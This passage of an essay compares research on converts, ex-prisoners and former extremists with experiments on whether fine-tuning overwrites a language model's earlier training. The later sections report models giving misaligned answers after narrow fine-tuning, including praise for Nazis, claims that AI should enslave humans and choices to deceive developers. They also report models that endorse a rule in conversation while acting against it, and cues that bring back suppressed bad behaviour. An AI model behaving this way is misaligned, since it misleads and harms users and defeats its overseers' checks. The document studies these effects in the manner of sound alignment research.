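Lofland and Stark had an advantage over most researchers because they saw people before and during conversion. Stark says that converts later put doctrine at the center of their conversion stories, although it had played little part at first. But the model's seven conditions for conversion fit the 15 converts partly because the researchers drew them up from the same people. According to Breschel, Lofland later said he hadn't meant the model to apply to other groups. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) compared the model with American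 converts to a Buddhist movement and found the most support for the conditions about friendship and frequent contact with members.

The best-known figures on recruitment come from Stark and William Bainbridge's *Networks of Faith* (1980), which used records of Mormon missionaries' contacts. *Networks and Religion* (2014), a blog post, reports that the missionaries converted about one person in a thousand when they knocked on doors, 7 or 8% when they had a referral, and close to 50% when they met the person in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

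Friendship can't account for that whole difference, because someone who agrees to meet missionaries is probably already curious. Suppose a Mormon invites twenty friends to meet missionaries, two accept, and one of them converts. The conversion rate is 50% among those who came but 5% among those invited. Even 5% would be fifty times the rate for strangers, so friendship may matter a lot even if the 50% figure overstates its effect.

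Some groups recruit mainly outside personal networks. The Hare Krishnas found most members in public places, because converts had to cut their outside ties and so had few friends left to invite. Lewis (2014) found in *Sects & Stats* that personal networks weren't always the main way converts first met a new religion, and that a single movement's recruitment methods could change over time.

Personal ties also seem to keep people in a group. *Networks and Religion*, a scholarly review by Everton, describes a group studied by Stark and Bainbridge that expected the world to end soon. Of members closely related to its leaders, 14% left, compared with two-thirds of those who had no relatives in the group. The relatives may have stayed because they believed more firmly, or because leaving would have meant losing their families.

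### The Bennington women

The best-known research on whether people keep new attitudes after leaving the people who encouraged them began at Bennington College, a small women's college in Vermont. Theodore Newcomb, a psychologist who taught there, followed its students from 1935 to 1939 and published the results in *Personality and Social Change* (1943). Most of the students came from well-off Republican families, while most of their teachers supported Roosevelt's New Deal.

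Newcomb repeatedly gave the students a questionnaire about issues such as unions and unemployment relief. He also asked whom they preferred in the 1936 presidential election.

| Class in 1936 | Landon (Republican) | Roosevelt (Democrat) | Socialist or Communist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshmen | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Sophomores | 43% | 43% | 15% |
| Juniors and seniors | 15% | 54% | 30% |

Parents' politics don't explain the difference between older students and freshmen, since about 60% or more of the parents of each class preferred Landon. The questionnaires also showed individual women becoming less conservative during their time at Bennington. At Williams and Skidmore, seniors differed less from freshmen than at Bennington.

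Newcomb asked Bennington students to choose classmates who would represent the college well at a national gathering, and the classmates they chose were less conservative than average. Students who stayed conservative tended to be isolated at college or especially close to their parents.

Newcomb contacted the women again in 1960 and 1961, and reported in *Persistence and Change* (Newcomb, Koenig and colleagues, 1967) that most had kept their college views. About 60% had preferred Kennedy to Nixon, whereas fewer than a third of women from similar backgrounds would have been expected to. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991) reports a 1984 survey of more than 300 of the women, many of them about seventy. In that survey, 73% preferred the Democrat, Mondale, to Reagan, compared with roughly a quarter of women of similar age and education.

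Women could stay liberal without their Bennington teachers and classmates around them, but those who did tended to have husbands and friends who agreed with them. Those who moved back toward their parents' politics had often married conservative men. Newcomb thought the women had partly chosen people who would support their views, and that these people then helped the views last.

These were political attitudes rather than values in Schwartz's sense. A woman could switch from Landon to Roosevelt because she had learned more about unemployment, without any change in how much she cared about poor people. The students were also at an age when values change relatively easily. A man who leaves a strict congregation at thirty-five may be harder to change, and nobody knows whether his new views would last as long.

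### A hurricane and a war

The influence of husbands and friends is hard to study because people choose them. The sociologist David Kirk found a case where a disaster limited that choice. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina wrecked many of the New Orleans neighborhoods that prisoners would otherwise have gone home to. Before the storm, about three-quarters of released prisoners from the area returned to the parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county) where they were convicted, but only about half did afterward.

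In *A Natural Experiment on Residential Change and Recidivism* (2009), Kirk compared people released from prison before and after Hurricane Katrina. Simply comparing those who moved with those who went home could have been misleading, because a man who moves to Houston for a job might have stayed out of trouble anyway. Kirk estimated that, for people who moved because of the storm, moving to another parish lowered the chance of going back to prison within a year by about 15 percentage points.

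The calculation is valid only if the storm affected reimprisonment solely by making people move. If it made 25 more people in every 100 move, and each became 15 percentage points less likely to return to prison, the rate for all 100 would fall by about four points. Disrupted policing or parole supervision could also change the rate by that much. Kirk tried to adjust for such disruptions, but no adjustment can completely separate the effect of moving from the other effects of a disaster this large.

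Moving seems to have prevented some returns to prison, not just delayed them. In *Residential Change as a Turning Point in the Life Course of Crime* (2012), Kirk found that after three years, people who moved were still less likely to have returned to prison than people who had gone home. Their risk was never higher than the other group's during that time.

Soldiers returning from the Vietnam War are a second case, in which nearly everyone changed surroundings. The sociologist Lee Robins led a study of American enlisted men who came home in September 1971, including many whose urine had tested positive for drugs as they left Vietnam. Her team interviewed them eight to twelve months later and again about three years after their return, and checked their answers with new urine tests.

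About a third of the American soldiers studied had tried heroin in Vietnam, and about a fifth had become addicted. In *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* (1993), Robins reports that only 5% of the addicted men were addicted again within ten months of returning. Over three years, 12% relapsed into addiction, usually briefly. Most Americans treated for heroin addiction at the time relapsed much more quickly.

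Veterans who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam could still get it at home. About half used it at least once after returning, but most of these men didn't become addicted again. However, coming home changed much more than the people around them. In Vietnam, heroin had been cheap and pure enough to smoke, and men took it in the middle of a war. At home it was expensive, users usually injected it, and the veterans had jobs and families to think about.

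In both cases, people ended up away from where they had committed crimes or used heroin, and most did better than expected at staying out of trouble. Neither case shows how much of the effect came from other people. The ex-prisoners were separated from old accomplices, but also from familiar places to steal or sell drugs. Kirk's later research does suggest that the people around someone matter, since ex-prisoners were more likely to return to prison when many other ex-prisoners had settled in the same neighborhood.

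Both studies also measured behavior, not values. A veteran may never have thought heroin was good, even when he was taking it every day.

### Support and anger among former extremists

Former white supremacists can at least describe how their relationships affected their beliefs. In *Anger from Within*, Simi, Windisch and colleagues (2019) analyzed interviews with 40 of them and identified the event that did most to make each person leave. Disillusionment played a part for 26 people, family or friends for 18, and violence for 14. Many gave more than one reason.

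When describing the event, 34 of the 40 expressed feelings such as hostility, frustration or tension. They were often angry that other members had betrayed them or didn't live up to what the movement preached. Seth, for example, watched a man speak against drugs and later saw him with a needle in his arm.

Seth was judging the man by a rule that the movement taught, so his anger didn't necessarily change his values. Doug, by contrast, reacted to his own violence. About a month after his son was born, he beat a man with the blunt end of a hatchet. He had attacked others before, but this time his guilt was so strong that he cut all ties with the movement.

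We don't know how many members feel the same anger and stay. Thirteen of the 40 said they had gone along with the group despite earlier doubts, so unhappiness alone may not be enough to make someone leave. Bryan had doubts but stayed because he had brought his friends in, and he left when they did. A few months later, his friends joined a similar group and told him to cut off people outside it. He refused, so this time he left his friends as well.

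A relationship outside the movement gave some people somewhere to go. Blake's mother fed him, helped him drink less and took him into her house while he still held his racist beliefs. She told him only later that his father had taught him better. Similarly, Miss Lee's converts made friends before they accepted her doctrine.

Gould (2021) interviewed twelve former members of white supremacist groups in the United States and Canada for *Hate Exhaustion, Emotional Support, and Desistance From White Supremacist Groups*. They said the hardest part of leaving was losing all their emotional support, rather than any lingering effect of the ideology. One interviewee, Emma, had to "start over from nothing". Another, Rachel, struggled to find a landlord or roommates, became suicidal and went to a crisis center several times.

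Some got help from people they had learned to hate. Vince rented an apartment from a Turkish Muslim who gave him food and paid him to repair a computer. For months Vince expected the man to reveal himself as a terrorist. Eventually he decided he was the "ugly guy" for thinking so.

All twelve interviewees said they now had the best support they'd ever had. Ten had found partners they considered healthy and supportive, and eight of those partners had never belonged to the movement. Almost all the interviewees worked or volunteered against racism or extremism, which gave them a new social circle and a public reason not to go back.

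It is harder to establish what happens to people who leave and don't find a new social circle. Gould's interviewees thought that many of them return because they can't bear being alone. This is plausible, and in terrorists' memoirs, ties to other terrorists were also linked with returning. But everyone Gould interviewed had stayed out, so they were guessing about other people's reasons. A fair test would follow a large group from the day they left and compare those who made new friends with those who didn't. Even then, the friendships might not explain the difference, because people who were already less attached to the movement might find it easier to make friends outside.

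### What would happen if they went back?

Friends and surroundings could make a change in someone's values last in two ways. New friends may keep reinforcing the new values, for example by praising him when he acts on them and arguing with him when he slips. Or his new surroundings may only remove what used to trigger his old values, so he still holds them but doesn't act on them.

Suppose Martin leaves his congregation, moves to a city and makes friends who admire independence. Both explanations predict that he will become less obedient there, but they predict different things if he then loses those friends or goes home.

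| What happens to Martin | If friends keep rebuilding his new values | If the city only removes the triggers |
|---|---|---|
| He stays in the city but loses his new friends | His independence fades over months | He stays as independent as before |
| He visits his old congregation for a weekend | He changes very little | He becomes obedient around the elders, then recovers |
| He moves home but speaks to his new friends every day | He stays fairly independent | He soon becomes obedient again |
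| He moves home and loses his new friends | He slowly becomes obedient | He quickly becomes obedient |

If leaving had completely replaced his obedience with independence, he would stay independent in all four cases, at least until the congregation taught him to obey again.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor either explanation. Animals' learned fears can return after extinction, which fits the idea of triggers. The student in Lofland and Stark's study slowly lost his belief after choosing his wife over the group, which fits the idea that friends had been sustaining it. But he had held it only tentatively, so it might have faded anyway.

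The Bennington results fit a version of the rebuilding explanation in which new people can replace old ones. They fit the trigger explanation less well, because many of the women returned to the kind of wealthy, conservative circles they had come from and still kept their new views. But the women could also have changed their minds for good reasons, which they could remember without anyone's help.

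Both explanations could be right about different parts of the same person. Martin's guilt might return as soon as he hears an elder's voice, while his opinion that people should think for themselves might weaken only after months without anyone who shares it. If so, moving away would protect him from the guilt, but he would need friends who share his opinion to keep it.

Loneliness makes the predictions harder to test, because a former white supremacist with no friends might go back only for company. Researchers would have to ask what he believed on the day he went back and again after several months with the group.

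### Do people just choose friends who agree with them?

Someone could object that people choose friends who already share their values, and that those friends do little to change them. A liberal Bennington graduate who married a liberal man might have stayed liberal without him. A former white supremacist who already rejects racism will find it easier to befriend a Muslim landlord.

Newcomb later found good evidence for this kind of selection. For *The Acquaintance Process* (1961), he gave free rooms in a house near the University of Michigan to male students who were strangers, and measured their attitudes before they met. At first the men tended to like those who lived near them. By the end of the semester, friendships formed more often between men who had agreed before they arrived, and their attitudes had changed little.

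People can both choose friends who resemble them and grow more like the friends they have. In *Homophily, Selection, and Socialization in Adolescent Friendships* (1978), the sociologist Denise Kandel followed friendships among high school students over a school year. Students who became friends were already more alike than other pairs, and then became even more alike. She judged that selection and influence were about equally important. Her participants were teenagers, though, whose opinions may change more easily than a middle-aged convert's.

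Random assignment rules out the possibility that people chose companions who already shared their views. *Empathy or Antipathy?* (Boisjoly, Duncan and colleagues, 2006) studied first-year students whose university had assigned their roommates at random. White students with Black roommates later supported affirmative action more than white students with white roommates did. So people who didn't choose each other can still affect each other's attitudes, though supporting a policy is a much smaller change than giving up a religion.

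Selection is therefore a serious problem for the Mormon conversion rates and for Gould's account of supportive partners, but much less so for the Katrina study, because the storm left many people unable to go home whether or not they wanted to.

Friends and spouses can still matter even when people choose them for their shared values. A woman may marry a man at twenty-five because they agree, but without him she might have drifted back toward her parents' views by forty-five. Researchers could test this by studying people who lost a like-minded spouse through death rather than divorce. If a widow's views move toward those of whoever she sees most afterward, her husband was probably helping her keep them. If her views stay the same, she may have relied on him less than their marriage suggested.

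## Does any of this tell us whether fine-tuning overwrites what a language model learned earlier?

Research on converts and former extremists can't tell us whether fine-tuning overwrites what a language model learned earlier, though it suggests some useful tests. Experiments on the models themselves are much better evidence. They show that a skill can survive in a model that no longer displays it, but the results on anything resembling values are mixed.

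A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers run the model through text, often hundreds of billions of tokens, and adjust the parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The model learns grammar, facts and many styles of writing this way.

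In fine-tuning, developers adjust the parameters further with much less data, which they choose to shape the model's behavior. They might use thousands of questions with polite, accurate answers, or score the model's own answers and make the high-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning can turn a model that continues any text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. Some developers add a stage called midtraining towards the end of pretraining, with more carefully selected documents.

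### What stands for what?

If a person's earlier commitments are like pretraining and a conversion or exit is like fine-tuning, the human evidence is mixed. Former believers in Belgium were almost as untraditional as people who had never been religious, which would suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite earlier learning. But Teddy still got goose bumps at a swastika after rejecting the white supremacist movement, so fine-tuning may only suppress what was learned earlier.

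But it isn't obvious which part of a life corresponds to pretraining, and the analogy can predict either relapse or recovery depending on which part we choose. Martin joined his congregation at twenty and left at thirty-five. If those fifteen years are the pretraining, a model that drifts back to its pretrained behavior is like Martin becoming obedient again. However, pretraining comes first and teaches a model most of what it can do, so Martin's childhood may be a better match. Joining would then be one round of fine-tuning and leaving another, and drifting back would make him more like he was at nineteen, before he met the elders.

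### Do fine-tuned models drift back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behavior when trained further. They fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desired behavior, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models' scores fell quickly at first and then leveled off. Models trained on more examples of the desired behavior started higher, but fell faster and finished lower. In further experiments, this "rebound" was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

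Falling scores alone wouldn't show that something the model learned earlier had come back, since the later examples taught the bad behavior directly. The lower final score is more interesting, because we would expect extra good training to improve a model, or at least not make it worse.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning. They trained later snapshots to imitate earlier ones, and vice versa. Imitating an earlier snapshot was easier in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin. This is consistent with fine-tuned models tending to return to their pretrained behavior, but the earlier snapshots' answers may just have been easier to imitate.

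Ji and colleagues explain the pull by the amount of data. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data, and derive how a little new training would affect its fit to the older data:

damage to fine-tuning / damage to pretraining ≈ size of pretraining data / size of fine-tuning data

Ji and colleagues derive that if pretraining used a thousand times as much data as fine-tuning, a little further training would damage the fine-tuning roughly a thousand times as much as it damaged the pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on their account. But the derivation relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed, and they didn't test it across a model's whole training. It also implies that pretraining lasts because it uses so much data, not because it comes first.

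### A model that seemed to have forgotten Korean

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of whether fine-tuning suppresses or overwrites earlier learning, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output on Korean and English text until the two behaved almost identically. When they then gave both models the same training in Korean, the model that used to know Korean learned it much faster.

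Anyone who saw only the bilingual model's output before that last step would have concluded that its Korean was gone. Suppression would produce the same pattern in Martin, whose obedience would come back fast because he had nothing to relearn. Lee and colleagues found this pattern with multiplication and division too.

They also trained a new model to copy the English-only one. It behaved the same way, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. So what remained of the Korean was in the old model's parameters, and copying the behavior into a new model didn't transfer it. This method has no equivalent for a former cult member, who has to learn new habits with the same brain.

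The language models in this experiment had only 100 million parameters, and Korean is a skill rather than a value. Traces of a language could be easier or harder for a model to keep than traces of a preference.

### Does earlier training last longer?

If removing knowledge leaves traces, developers may do better never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons out of the pretraining data for several models with 6.9 billion parameters, without harming the models' other abilities. The filtered models substantially resisted learning the missing material through 300 million tokens of later training on it, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt.

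O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. A precise fact may appear in only a few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without knowing any precise facts. Values are more like propensities, so filtering's success with biology is weak evidence about them.

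Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied propensities directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models that differed only in how the training text portrayed AI, then tested them on dilemmas with a safe option and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving the developers. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate was 9% for a model trained on text that included about 1% invented documents about well-behaved AIs. Both models then went through identical fine-tuning, and much of the difference between them survived. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the second 9%.

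A third model, whose pretraining included extra documents about AIs behaving badly, was the worst of the three before fine-tuning, at 51%, but did better than the model pretrained on ordinary text afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behavior may make it easier to train that behavior away later. If so, what a model learned first can affect its behavior after fine-tuning without simply persisting.

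To separate timing from quantity, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short moral reflections to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. One model received the reflections throughout pretraining, and another received them only at the end. On dilemmas that training hadn't targeted, the early model's choices put truthfulness and justice first. The late model's choices put learning and creativity first, like those of models that never received the reflections. Ji and colleagues' account can't explain this difference, because both models received the same amount of material.

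Timing mattered less for other behavior. The late reflections worked at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. Tice and colleagues also found that adding their documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit. The documents described situations much like those in the test questions, which may be why adding them late was enough.

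The best evidence that fine-tuning can override earlier training comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), in which models chose which ship to send on a fictional trade route. The researchers first trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when that costs money. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favor profit over the charter, the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

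Those few examples may have had so much influence because all 8,192 were consistent with seeking profit, while only 98% were consistent with the charter. The charter documents came after ordinary pretraining, so they don't test how long what a model learns in pretraining lasts. Even so, training a model on a large amount of material about a motive doesn't guarantee that the motive will survive a little contrary evidence.

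In conversation, the model trained on the 164 changed examples endorsed the charter about as often as the model trained without them. In a related experiment, a different model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the profitable ship anyway. Asking these models only about their principles would not have revealed the change.

### Small changes with broad effects

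Fine-tuning can also change behavior that its examples never mention. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before. Some of these answers included praise for Nazi ideology or claims that AI should enslave humans. The figure was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect.

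The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The programming examples didn't teach the model about Nazis, so it must have learned about them earlier. Fine-tuning seems to have changed which parts of its earlier learning the model used, which is neither simple overwriting nor simple suppression. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, which also suggests that the model's earlier state still affects its answers.

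Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such wide effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. In most cases, stopping the training early prevented it, and the model lost little of its skill at the task. After a closer look at one model, Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would be enough.

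### What happens when the old cues return?

Developers can try to correct a misaligned model by training it on good examples, either mixed in with the bad ones or afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried both. They then asked the models ordinary questions, with and without a cue from the bad training. For models trained on flawed code, for example, the cue was an instruction to format the answer like code.

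| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, then 10,000 good examples | Code formatting | Near zero | 0.41% |
| 20% flawed code, mixed with good examples | Code formatting | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% flawed code, mixed with good examples | Code formatting | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, mixed with safe recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
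| Flawed code that users requested for teaching | A similar teaching request | Near zero | 7.1% |

The first four rows are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1. The fish result comes from a single question, and the other rows are averages over several questions.

In the middle rows, the good and bad examples came in the same round of training, so the model learned to behave differently in different situations, as a man can be gentle at home and brutal at rallies. The large effects in those rows therefore don't show an old disposition surviving a later change.

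The top row is much closer to someone leaving a group, since the good training came after the bad. There the cue brought back only about four misaligned answers in a thousand. GPT-4o without any of this training gave none, so some effect of the bad training remained. But the later training had removed nearly all of the bad behavior that this cue could bring out, though another cue might have brought out more.

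### Where the analogy fails

Martin decided to leave. He may have put it off for years and argued with his father about it, and he can explain his reasons, even if he gets some of them wrong. A model's fine-tuning examples, by contrast, are chosen by its developers. When Ji and colleagues write that models "resist" alignment, they mean that training in one direction produces a larger error than training in the other, not that a model deliberately refuses, as a Hare Krishna devotee does when he won't get into his mother's car.

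People also live among others who help them keep their new values or draw them back to the old ones. A model's parameters stay the same until someone trains it again, so they don't drift back during years of isolation, as a person's values might. A prompt can act somewhat like surroundings, as the code formatting did, but it doesn't change the parameters.

Another difference is that a person has one life history, whereas pretraining text comes from many authors who disagree. A model may learn to continue both a sermon and an attack on religion. Minder and colleagues describe the usual assistant as a mixture of fragments from many speakers. On that view, a fine-tuned model has no single earlier commitment to return to. A hostile answer might come from one of the many speakers it learned to imitate, and calling that speaker the model's real self would be arbitrary.

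Superficial similarities can also mislead. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When they later told the models never to adopt unexpected characters, some of the models called themselves Hitler. Instructions that shared only a few words with the original one also had this effect, so the wording is a likelier cause than suppressing a forbidden thought, despite the resemblance to the rebound in the white bear experiment.

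The human evidence would also have been a poor guide to emergent misalignment. People's traits barely change even when they adopt a new religion. An accountant who learns to pad invoices may become more dishonest in other ways, but we wouldn't expect him to start praising Nazis.

Researchers can copy a model, fine-tune only one of the copies, and give both the same test, which they could never do with people. They don't have to match converts with similar people who didn't convert, or rely on anyone's memory of the past. They can also examine a model's internal parts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that control how a model uses earlier parts of a text, across several misaligned versions. It ranked them by their connection with misaligned answers, and three of the top five were in the same places in every version.

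### Is the analogy still useful?

The best argument for the analogy is that researchers who study people have dealt with some of the same measurement problems for much longer. They learned to test belief and behavior separately, which would also have caught the change in Baines and colleagues' models. Low reoffending rates under supervision turned out to be weak evidence that prisoners had changed, and a clean result on standard questions is similarly weak evidence that a model has changed. Former white supremacists' old reactions often came back when they encountered the movement's music or images, so it is also sensible to test a model for relapse using cues from its earlier training.

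In the experiment proposed earlier, some people who leave a congregation would hear an elder's voice before a test of obedience, and others would hear a stranger's. Dubiński and colleagues ran a very similar test, asking the same questions with and without an old cue. Someone who knew the research on leavers might well have thought of their test.

Betley and colleagues noticed that misalignment was stronger when questions resembled the training examples, and rats also respond to old cues after extinction. Almost anything that learns different responses for different situations could do the same, so this similarity between people and models doesn't show that they change in the same way. Figures from studies of people don't apply to models either. Belgium's rate of terrorist recidivism, for example, doesn't help estimate how often a corrected model will misbehave.

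The analogy can also make a conclusion seem better supported than it is. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes the evidence from models as showing that behavior learned in fine-tuning is quickly erased by further fine-tuning, while behavior learned in pretraining is far more robust. This may be easier to accept because it resembles the familiar idea that beliefs formed in childhood are harder to change than those formed in adulthood. But people often leave their childhood religion permanently, and experiments on models have produced conflicting results on when the effects of earlier training survive later training.

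We can therefore use human cases to think of tests for models, but not to predict the results. Findings about models need the same caution when applied to people. The model that relearned Korean so quickly shows that a disposition can survive without any visible sign, but it isn't evidence that Martin's obedience has survived.
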